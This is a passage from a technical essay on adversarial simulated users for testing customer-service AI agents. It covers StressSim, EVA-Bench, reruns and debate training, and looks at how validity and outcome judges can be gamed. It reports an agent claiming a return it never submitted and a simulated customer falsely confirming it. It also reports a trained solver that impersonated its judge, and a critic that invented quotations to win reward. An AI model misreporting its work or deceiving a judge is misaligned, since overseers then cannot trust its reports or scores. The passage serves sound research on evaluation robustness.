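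Other cases fall in between. In a conversation that Sharma and colleagues published, the user booked a restaurant table for Sunday at 12:00 and then asked, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The user meant a train but had not mentioned one. The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, moved the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. Careful agents ask before they change a confirmed booking, so this part of the test seems fair. But the agent then announced the new booking, and the user started discussing trains without objecting. A real diner would probably have objected, and the agent could then have corrected the mistake.

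### When the goal state is wrong

The argument so far depends on the goal state being right, but 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks have known problems. These include incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions, according to Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which links to a version with only the other 26 tasks.

Some of these flaws help an adversarial user more than others. If the answer key is wrong, a correct agent may fail no matter what the user does. The user gets an unearned reward but learns nothing from it, because every tactic gets the same reward. An ambiguous description helps the user more. If the instructions don't specify the refund method and the goal state assumes the original card, the user can choose a gift card and make a correct agent fail. This breaks no rule and involves no lie, so training can teach the user to do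 it every time.

A goal state can also leave out a legitimate solution, as in another case from Cao and colleagues. The simulated customer wants to cancel a flight because of a family emergency. Her ticket doesn't allow it, and the task tests whether the agent refuses. The agent, again GPT-5, correctly refused to cancel the flight, change the date or add insurance. It then found her a new flight on the day she wanted, for $186 including insurance, and asked her to confirm. She replied, "Yes, please go ahead and book it," and included the stop marker in the same message.

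The agent never got the chance to book the flight, so the database stayed unchanged. The episode passed because this matched the goal state. Cao and colleagues point out that it would have failed if the agent had made the booking, even though the airline's policy allowed it and the customer had agreed. The written criteria for the task prohibited only cancelling or changing the old reservation, but a new booking would also have failed the database comparison.

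Here the customer's early exit saved the agent from a false failure verdict. An adversarial user rewarded through the same check would have a reason to stay for one more turn. It could accept the agent's offer, wait for the booking and collect its reward, and nobody reading the conversation would find anything wrong with its behaviour. Rules for the user's conduct can't prevent this kind of failure, so the developer has to correct the goal state.

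Cao and colleagues' language model judge, another copy of GPT-5, marked the agent down for not making the booking, but they attribute the missing booking to the simulator. They found the same problem in several conversations with other agents, where the judge held the agent responsible for something it had no turn left to do.

### StressSim

Most rules against spoiled episodes are meant to separate difficult users from impossible ones. Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's score barely changes when users commit the most common violations, so it is a poor guide. The most developed alternative for adversarial users is StressSim, a system by Sharma and colleagues.

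StressSim divides the simulated user into three parts, all run by GPT-5.4 nano. A tracker updates the user's private list of sub-goals. A planner reads the goal, the list and the conversation, and decides which facts to give in the next message, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to end the conversation. A speaker puts the plan into words. It receives only the plan, so it can't add tactics of its own.

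The search changes only the planner's instructions. For each task, it tries several versions in conversations with the agent and selects the best valid ones. Another language model reads how those conversations went and writes new versions. After four rounds and 20 trial conversations, the search returns the version with the highest score.

A conversation is valid only if it meets six conditions, which two calls to a language model judge:

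| Condition | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Information coverage | State, confirm or agree to every fact the agent needs, before the agent supplies it |
| Natural | Sound like a plausible customer and not like someone testing a system |
| Self-consistent | Not contradict its own earlier goals, limits or booking intentions |
| Progressive | Not block progress on purpose once the agent has had reasonable clarification |
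| Non-repetitive | Not keep repeating the same request, correction or complaint |
| Goal-seeking | Really try to get the assigned task done |

A simulated user may be frustrated, cautious or confused and still pass. The judge's instructions also warn about a user who reveals all the required facts but avoids realistic progress, because such a user could otherwise easily satisfy the coverage condition.

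Under the scoring formula given earlier, where β is the penalty for an invalid conversation, valid conversations score between −1 and 0. With β at 5, an invalid one scores −5 or less, so a walkout that the judge catches scores worse than an honest attempt that causes no failures. The judge can deter walkouts without catching most of them. Suppose the agent completes 75% of its sub-tasks with an honest prober, who therefore scores −0.75. If the judge catches a walkout with probability d, walking out scores −5d on average, which is better than −0.75 only if d is below 15%. With β at 2, the threshold would be 37.5%.

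In tests on MultiWOZ, weakening the penalty by lowering β from 10 to 2 had a modest effect. The search had more freedom to make the agent fail, and the agent's chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 42% to 34%. But more of the conversations broke the rules, and the share of first attempts that were valid fell from 98% to 90%.

### What the search found

Sharma and colleagues' main measure is pass^4, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task four times out of four. They collected five valid conversations per task. A task scores 1 if all five succeeded, 0.2 if four did, and 0 otherwise, so even occasional failures lower the average a lot.

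| Agent and tasks | pass^4 with a standard user | pass^4 with StressSim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, τ-bench retail | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, τ-bench retail | 0.296 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, τ-bench airline | 0.244 | 0.076 |
| Kimi K2.6, τ-bench airline | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, MultiWOZ | 0.916 | 0.620 |
| Kimi K2.6, MultiWOZ | 0.820 | 0.384 |

The retail results are better evidence than the airline results, because Sharma and colleagues used all 50 of the original airline tasks, including the 24 with known problems. All the agents also ran with low reasoning effort, and might have resisted better with more.

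The tactics seem to have exploited weaknesses of particular agents. When Sharma and colleagues used the instructions that had worked on Gemini 3.8 Flash against GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^4 stayed at about 0.30. It fell to 0.112 only when they ran the search against GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Walking out or withholding the order number would have worked on both agents. It is therefore useful to test a tactic on several agents, because one that defeats them all may well have made the task impossible. The test isn't conclusive, since agents can share real weaknesses. For instance, instructions written for GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's pass^4 to 0.184.

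Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the tactics into eight families. The most common on τ-bench was staged disclosure, in which the user holds back a fact or a second request until the conversation reaches a certain point. It accounted for 34% of the optimized instructions. Another 18% involved coordinating several items or orders, 14% involved changing or withholding consent just before the agent commits to an action, and 8% involved making requests in an order where an early step could block a later one. None of the eight families is defined by denying finished work, which is expected because the score comes from the environment state.

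Two published examples show failures that the user plainly did not invent. In one, a customer chose and confirmed a replacement for a broken office chair. GPT-5.4 nano announced the right exchange, but its tool call exchanged the chair for an identical one. In the other, a customer wanted to return a kettle and a keyboard. Kimi K2.6 wrote that it had submitted the return and recorded the refund, but it never called the return tool.

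The customer in the second example even replied, falsely, that it had submitted the return and could see the recorded refund. An outcome judge reading only the conversation would have seen both parties agree that the return had gone through. The state check showed that it had not, and the adversarial user earned its reward without complaining about the outcome.

### Blocking bad endings and rerunning spoiled episodes

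Shim and colleagues, who wrote their difficult behaviours by hand, prevent some violations during the conversation. A language model divides the user's goal into separate facts and tracks which ones the user has given. If the user tries to leave before giving them all, another module adds the missing facts to the message. An ending verifier then checks whether the agent still has something to do or is waiting for an answer. If so, it deletes the stop marker and the conversation continues. This check would have kept the customer flying from Dallas to Newark in the conversation until the booking was made.

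The simulator makes impatient users angry only if the agent has said that it failed, or if they have supplied everything and are still waiting. They then threaten, insult or hurry the agent. This makes complaints less arbitrary, but an angry user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation, even after the agent has solved the problem.

After each conversation, a language model checks whether the user conveyed every fact, and Shim and colleagues rerun the episode if anything is missing. In an analysis of 1,230 conversations, this check flagged 37. It was wrong about 18, usually because the user had worded a fact differently, such as saying "Visa" for a credit card. In 10 others, the missing fact was a fallback that never became relevant, such as which flight to book if the first choice was full. The remaining 9 left out background details, such as an interest in gaming. None of the 37 was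 a clear case of a user withholding something the agent needed. The other modules may already have prevented such withholding, but the result also shows that requiring every fact can mean rejecting good conversations.

*EVA-Bench* uses reruns too, but its check looks for harm to the database. A judge, GPT-5.2, reads the whole conversation, the agent's tool calls and the caller's private instructions. It marks an episode as corrupted if the caller did one of five things:

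- made a request outside its goal that led to an extra change
- hung up before the agent could make a necessary change
- failed to give a fact that the agent had asked for and needed
- repeated a request in a loop until the agent made the same change more than once
- broke its instructions about which options to accept, so that the agent made the wrong change

Lapses that don't affect the database don't count. The judge also has to consider what the caller could know. A caller who hangs up after the agent says "I'm submitting your request now" has done nothing wrong, even if the tool log shows that the agent submitted nothing. The judge can always use the log to clear the caller, but can't blame them solely because a change is missing from it.

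*EVA-Bench* had to rerun 12.0% of trials across four voice agents, nearly always because of the caller's behaviour. Of 714 trials the judge flagged, 63.9% involved hanging up too early, 52.9% a broken instruction about options and 28.6% a missing fact. Many had more than one problem, and none involved duplicate changes. Callers hung up early even though their instructions prohibited ending the call in the same turn as giving approval or information. These callers were not rewarded for making the agent fail, so an instruction alone is unlikely to restrain callers who are.

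Reruns are a reasonable remedy for accidental violations, but they can encourage violations in adversarial training. Suppose the developer discards every walkout the judge catches and rewards the user for failures in the remaining episodes. The user then gets no penalty for a caught walkout and a reward of 1 for an undetected one, so training reinforces walking out. StressSim avoids this by penalizing invalid conversations during the search. It discards and repeats them only afterwards, when it measures the agent.

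### What the validity judges can miss

All three systems use language models to judge whether the user behaved properly. Sharma and colleagues warn that if a judge also decided task success, their search could become "vulnerable to reward hacking of the judge". Their validity judge could be exploited in the same way, because a user who breaks the rules unnoticed avoids the penalty.

The danger is smaller, however, than with an outcome judge, where deception earns the user a reward for a failure that never happened. Deceiving a validity judge earns nothing unless the records also show a failure, so the user still has to get the agent to do something wrong or prevent it from finishing.

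Two people checked StressSim's judge on 100 conversations, about half of which it had marked invalid. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the overall verdict, the judge's agreement was 0.679 with one annotator and 0.840 with the other. Agreement was lowest on information coverage, at 0.343 and 0.736, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately on this condition, at 0.525. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 13 conversations for missing information. One annotator agreed with 3 of these flags and the other with 8, and neither found a case that the judge had missed.

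Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error, since it keeps invalid conversations out of the results. That is true of information coverage, but the overall verdict also had errors in the other direction. Of the 51 conversations that the judge passed, one annotator considered 5 invalid and the other 3. The judge caught about 90% of the invalid conversations in the sample, but it would probably catch a smaller share in normal use, because it had flagged half of the sample and normally flags only about 5% of conversations with StressSim users.

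Suppose the same error rates apply to 1,000 first attempts, of which the judge passes 950 and flags 50. By the second annotator's standard, about 56 of the passed conversations and 45 of the flagged ones would be invalid, so the judge would have caught 45 of 101 invalid conversations, or 45%. By the first annotator's standard, it would have caught about 30%. Both estimates rest on only a few conversations, but they are well above the 15% at which walking out would become worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

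That calculation used averages, but the published algorithm scores each version of the planner's instructions on a single trial conversation. If the judge misses a walkout in that conversation, the version scores 0, the highest score possible, and can win the search. With a 5% chance of a miss and ten versions that try the trick, the chance of at least one miss is 40%. Retesting the leading versions before choosing one would make such a win much less likely.

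The judge may also be lenient about some violations. The customer with the broken chair called the situation stressful "like a debt I can't shake" and opened a later message with "chef's knife ready". Few real customers write like this, yet the conversation appears among the representative failures. The odd phrasing probably didn't cause the wrong tool call, but it suggests that the naturalness condition doesn't exclude much.

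False denials in mid-conversation are harder for these judges to catch, because neither StressSim's judge nor Shim and colleagues' modules check the user's claims against the order record:

| | Sharma and colleagues | Shim and colleagues | *EVA-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for judging the user | Conversation and required facts | Conversation and required facts | Conversation, tool log and private instructions |
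| User withholds a fact | Penalty | Simulator adds the fact, or reruns the episode | Rerun if it prevented a change |
| User leaves too early | Penalty if the judge finds that the user wasn't seeking its goal | Simulator deletes the stop marker | Rerun if it prevented a change |
| User denies finished work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Rerun if repeated requests caused duplicate changes |

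A StressSim user could falsely write "You still haven't set up my return" and meet all six conditions. The message sounds natural, is consistent with the user's goal and could come from a frustrated customer. The planner can even include a deliberate mistake in its plan. This gap in the rules does little harm when the agent can look up the order, because the lie is then a fair test. It matters more when the agent has to take the user's word, as with the phone. *EVA-Bench*'s judge has the tool log, but a single denial that causes one duplicate refund doesn't clearly fit any of its five categories, because the caller hasn't repeated itself in a loop.

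*EVA-Bench* reports that its judge made no errors in three runs on a set of human-labelled examples. Those examples came from callers who failed by accident. A caller trained against the judge might find violations that look different from those in the set.

Programs can handle some of this work without interpreting the conversation. The developer can give the agent one more turn after the stop marker, to stop walkouts that come with a final approval. A program can also compare the user's tool calls with the steps the task requires, to catch a user who skips or undoes a repair. Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that this comparison is worth making even when a language model also grades the user. In 20 of the 54 telecom episodes where the user had skipped a required action, the grader applied a criterion about that action and still passed the user.

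A program can also run the state check after every tool call, not only at the end. If order 4471 reached the goal state at the fifth call and left it at the seventh, the developer can read what the customer wrote between those calls. A validity judge given the order record from that moment could compare it with the customer's claim. The judge would still have to interpret ambiguous claims such as "I don't see my refund".

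## When the outcome leaves no record to check

A state check works for the kettle return because the agent's tool changes an order record. If the customer had asked which kettle suits hard water, a good answer and a bad one would have left the shop's database unchanged. Tutoring, persuasion, emotional support and much complaint handling have this problem too, because the agent is trying to change what a person knows, wants or feels.

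| Task | Result the developer wants | What a program could check | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A sound decision | Prices, dates and other facts in the answer | Whether the advice seems suitable |
| Tutoring | A student who understands | Answers to a test afterwards | How hard the student tries on the test |
| Persuasion | A changed intention | A donation or a sale | Whether to donate or buy |
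| Complaint handling | A fair settlement | Refunds, vouchers and earlier messages | Whether to accept the settlement |

A record of the outcome is not enough if the simulated user controls what goes into it. A simulated student rewarded for finding failures can deliberately answer the test questions wrong, much as the restaurant owner in SEAD could turn down a good offer.

### When the user's reaction is the result

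For persuasion and emotional support, Liu and colleagues estimate the user's state of mind. They wrote a target state for each task, such as a receptive user who intends to donate to charity. A fixed model reads the conversation and estimates the user's beliefs, desires, intentions, receptivity, confidence and mood as a list of numbers, z. If the user starts at z₀ and the target is z*, progress is

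s = (z − z₀)·(z* − z₀) / |z* − z₀|²

The value of s is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. The published formula also weights the components. The simulated user's reward is higher when s rises less.

Because the estimate comes from the conversation, a user who writes "I'm still not convinced" can lower it however good the agent's argument was. The main protection is the reward's rationality term, which comes from a judge that agreed with human labels on 91.8% of 425 turns. A user model in training could still learn to refuse in ways that the judge wrongly accepts.

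Liu and colleagues also use this judge in their evaluation. Their larger agent persuaded the adversarial user in 78.8% of conversations, or 56.6% if they counted only successes in which the user had behaved rationally. The stricter figure excludes successes in which the user gave in for no good reason, but still counts a conversation as a failure if the user refused for no good reason.

A customer's acceptance is a poor score in complaint handling too. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 scenarios built from real complaints to companies on the social network X. The scenarios have no working company database behind them. A language model judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the remedy was fair.

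In the retail scenarios, customers accepted Qwen3-32B's resolution 94.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 86.1% of the time. However, the judge scored Qwen lower on average (3.30 compared with 3.68), and Qwen offered about 63% more compensation. Qwen made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the story. An agent rewarded for acceptance could learn to offer customers compensation without finding out what went wrong.

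### The case for listening to users

Ignoring users also has drawbacks. After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the person playing the customer whether the agent had completed the task. People disputed a third of the benchmark's successes and judged 70.6% of the conversations it had scored as failures to be successes. Across 495 conversations, the Cramér's V between the two measures was 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. People's ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities were also nearly the same whether the benchmark had passed or failed the agent.

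So τ-bench's score is a poor guide to whether people liked the service. The study is weaker evidence about whether the score can detect a missing refund, because participants were playing a role with no money at stake, the benchmark has known scoring faults, and a participant who believed an invented refund was real would have reported success.

The argument for listening to users also applies more to people than to simulated users, even simulated users that aren't rewarded for finding failures. GPT-5.1, for example, rated the agents' overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, which seems the better way to measure satisfaction.

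### Separating opinions from events

The records can show whether a particular event occurred, but not whether the customer was content. Even when the agent only gives advice, the conversation includes events that somebody can check. If a customer writes, "You never told me this kettle has no filter," the transcript shows whether the agent did.

A developer can check the customer's factual claims against records and have the outcome judge rate only matters such as clarity and courtesy. A model would list the claims, and a program would compare each one with the order record, the tool log or the agent's messages. The judge would then receive the conversation with the contradicted claims marked as false.

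This would stop false reports that a record can refute, provided the first model extracts the claims correctly. But it gives an adversarial user an incentive to switch to complaints that nobody can refute, such as "I don't feel you've helped me." To remove that incentive, the developer can use the judge's rating to score the agent but leave it out of the simulated user's reward, as RL-ADA did. However, the user then no longer has an incentive to expose curt or confusing service.

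### Giving the judge computed evidence

Another partial remedy is to have a program summarize the tool log for the judge. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, did this at the communications company Dialpad, with 17 models and 500 scenarios based on real support calls. A program checked whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had tried an unavailable tool without recovering, and whether the conversation had ended. Five language model judges then received the transcript and any failures the program had found.

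With such evidence, a judge doesn't have to search a long log to settle a denial. However, an episode must pass both the program's checks and the judge. Like the earlier state check, this requirement protects against agents that falsely claim success but not against customers who falsely deny it. A developer worried about false denials could add a second rule that, if the log contains the successful call, the judge can't fail the episode for a missing call.

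The program's checks could not replace the judges because they didn't assess whether the agent had followed the policy, or whether a refusal or transfer was appropriate. Ministral-8B passed the checks in 86.8% of conversations, but the judges passed it in only 10.8% on average. The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient, and average agreement between pairs of judges was only moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.524). A discontented user could still influence the parts of the verdict that the program doesn't cover.

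If the tools have no database behind them, a model can try to reconstruct one. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at PayPal, where language models also simulated the tools. Another language model, the state tracker, inferred what a database would contain from the conversation and the tool calls. It changed an entry only if the tool had reported success. One judge compared this reconstructed state with the expected one and attributed each failure to either the agent or the user. A second judge flagged user statements that conflicted with the user's instructions or the agent's replies. The judges agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time.

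Reconstructing the state takes much less work than building a real environment. Chuang and colleagues point to AppWorld, whose engine took about 60,000 lines of code. But the tracker and both judges read the user's messages, so a false denial could affect all three. Giving the tracker only the tool calls and their results would protect the reconstructed state.

The second judge could also penalize honest users. If the agent invented a refund and the customer truthfully denied receiving it, the judge could flag the denial because it conflicts with the agent's reply. A flag should therefore prompt a check of the tool results and not count against the user by itself. Chuang and colleagues found unsupported user statements in only 0.67% of conversations, but their users were not rewarded for making the agent fail.

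### When the user and the records disagree

Developers can also set aside episodes in which the user reports failure but the available records suggest success. Su, Vandyke and colleagues did something similar with a spoken dialogue system in *Learning from Real Users* (2015). They paid people to ask the system for restaurants that met assigned requirements, such as a cheap one in the north of the city. An objective measure compared the system's answers with the assigned task, and participants also said whether they thought they had succeeded. The baseline system learned only from conversations where the two assessments agreed. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) uses the same rule and credits it to 2013 work by Gašić and colleagues.

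The rule was meant for careless callers, not dishonest ones. In the researchers' experience, paid callers departed from the assigned task at least 20% of the time, and the objective measure could then mark a system as failing even though it had done everything the caller asked. Under the rule, the baseline needed about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones, so it discarded about 41%.

With an adversarial simulated user, the rule would keep false failure verdicts out of the agent's training, but it could create two new problems. If the user complains every time, the rule discards every correct episode, and the agent has no successes to learn from. The remaining episodes are all real failures, so if the developer averages the user's reward over only those, the user gets a 1 however rarely the agent fails. Counting each discarded episode as 0 for the user solves the second problem, because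 the average is then the real failure rate.

Having people review the disagreements preserves the correct episodes, but it takes time. If the agent is correct in 800 of 1,000 episodes, a simulated user that denies 2% of the successes creates 16 episodes to review, and one that denies them all creates 800. In the second case, a random sample of 50 would probably be enough to show that the user is unreliable.

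Su and colleagues wanted to train a dialogue system on real callers, but nobody knows those callers' goals in advance, so success could not be measured objectively. They trained a neural network on simulated conversations with known outcomes to predict success, then used its predictions as the reward in conversations with paid callers. Callers rated 89.5% of conversations with the resulting system as successful, compared with 84.9% for the baseline. The network could also use all 500 training conversations. But the simulated callers stated their requests carefully and had no reason to lie. A predictor trained on such callers might treat a complaint as good evidence of failure, so a dishonest user could exploit it with false complaints.

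### Letting the agent's side answer

If a customer makes a false report in the last message, a developer could give the agent's side one more turn, addressed to the judge. The best evidence on this comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Google DeepMind model to solve maths problems. The model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and a weaker, fixed judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution. The critic's was the share against, which made it a failure-finding reward.

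Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

But the critic behaved much like the lying customer. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction and it learned to quibble instead. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge, even though the judge could see the solution.

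In this case, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate during training, and the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference in preliminary tests. In the kettle example, the agent's side could reply by pointing the judge to the tool result that shows "return requested", and the customer need not see this reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that only the solver's first answer matters once the model is in use. This makes it less of a problem that the solver's replies to the critic became accusatory and full of capital letters.

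Debate also has drawbacks. Without a length limit on its arguments, the critic won almost every time by writing more, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Training took more steps than with a judge alone. These results all come from maths problems with definite answers. If the dispute is about whether advice was helpful, neither side may have anything like a tool result to point to, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

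### Rewarding the difference between two agents

The developer can also change what the simulated user is rewarded for. The idea comes from PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested on mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. An adversary rewarded only when an agent fails can build a maze with no path to the exit. PAIRED adds a second agent and rewards the adversary for the difference between the two agents' scores. Neither agent can solve an impossible maze, so the adversary earns nothing for building one. In a difficult test maze, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for failure.

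For a simulated customer, the reward would be the reference agent's score minus the score of the agent under test. Suppose the reference agent really fails 10% of the time and the agent under test 25%, and the judge believes 60% of false denials:

| The customer's conduct | Reference agent's score | Tested agent's score | Customer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
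| Denies every success to both | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Denies only the tested agent's successes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A customer that lies to both agents loses more than half of its reward, and it would get none if the judge believed every lie. A customer that left immediately would also get no reward, because neither agent could finish the task.

But a simulated customer that lies to only one agent gets a high reward. The adversary in PAIRED can't do this, because it builds the maze before either agent enters and both get the same one. A simulated customer writes its messages during each conversation and might recognize an agent by the way it writes. The developer could have another model reword both agents' messages, but that might hide confusing wording that the test should catch.

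How the developer estimates the difference also matters. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the tested agent's average score from the reference agent's best score. With an outcome judge, this would bring back the reward for lying. Suppose both agents do the task correctly four times and the customer denies it every time. The judge has an 87% chance of passing at least one of the reference agent's attempts, while the tested agent averages 0.40. The customer would earn about 0.47 for lying to both agents and nothing for being honest. Using averages for both agents avoids this.

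In PAIRED, the second agent also trains to widen the difference, so it shares the adversary's goal. In a conversation, it could learn a phrase that tells the customer not to lie, which a fixed reference agent can't learn to do. However, the customer earns nothing for exposing a weakness that both agents share. If both would pay a second refund without checking the order, this reward doesn't train the customer to discover that.
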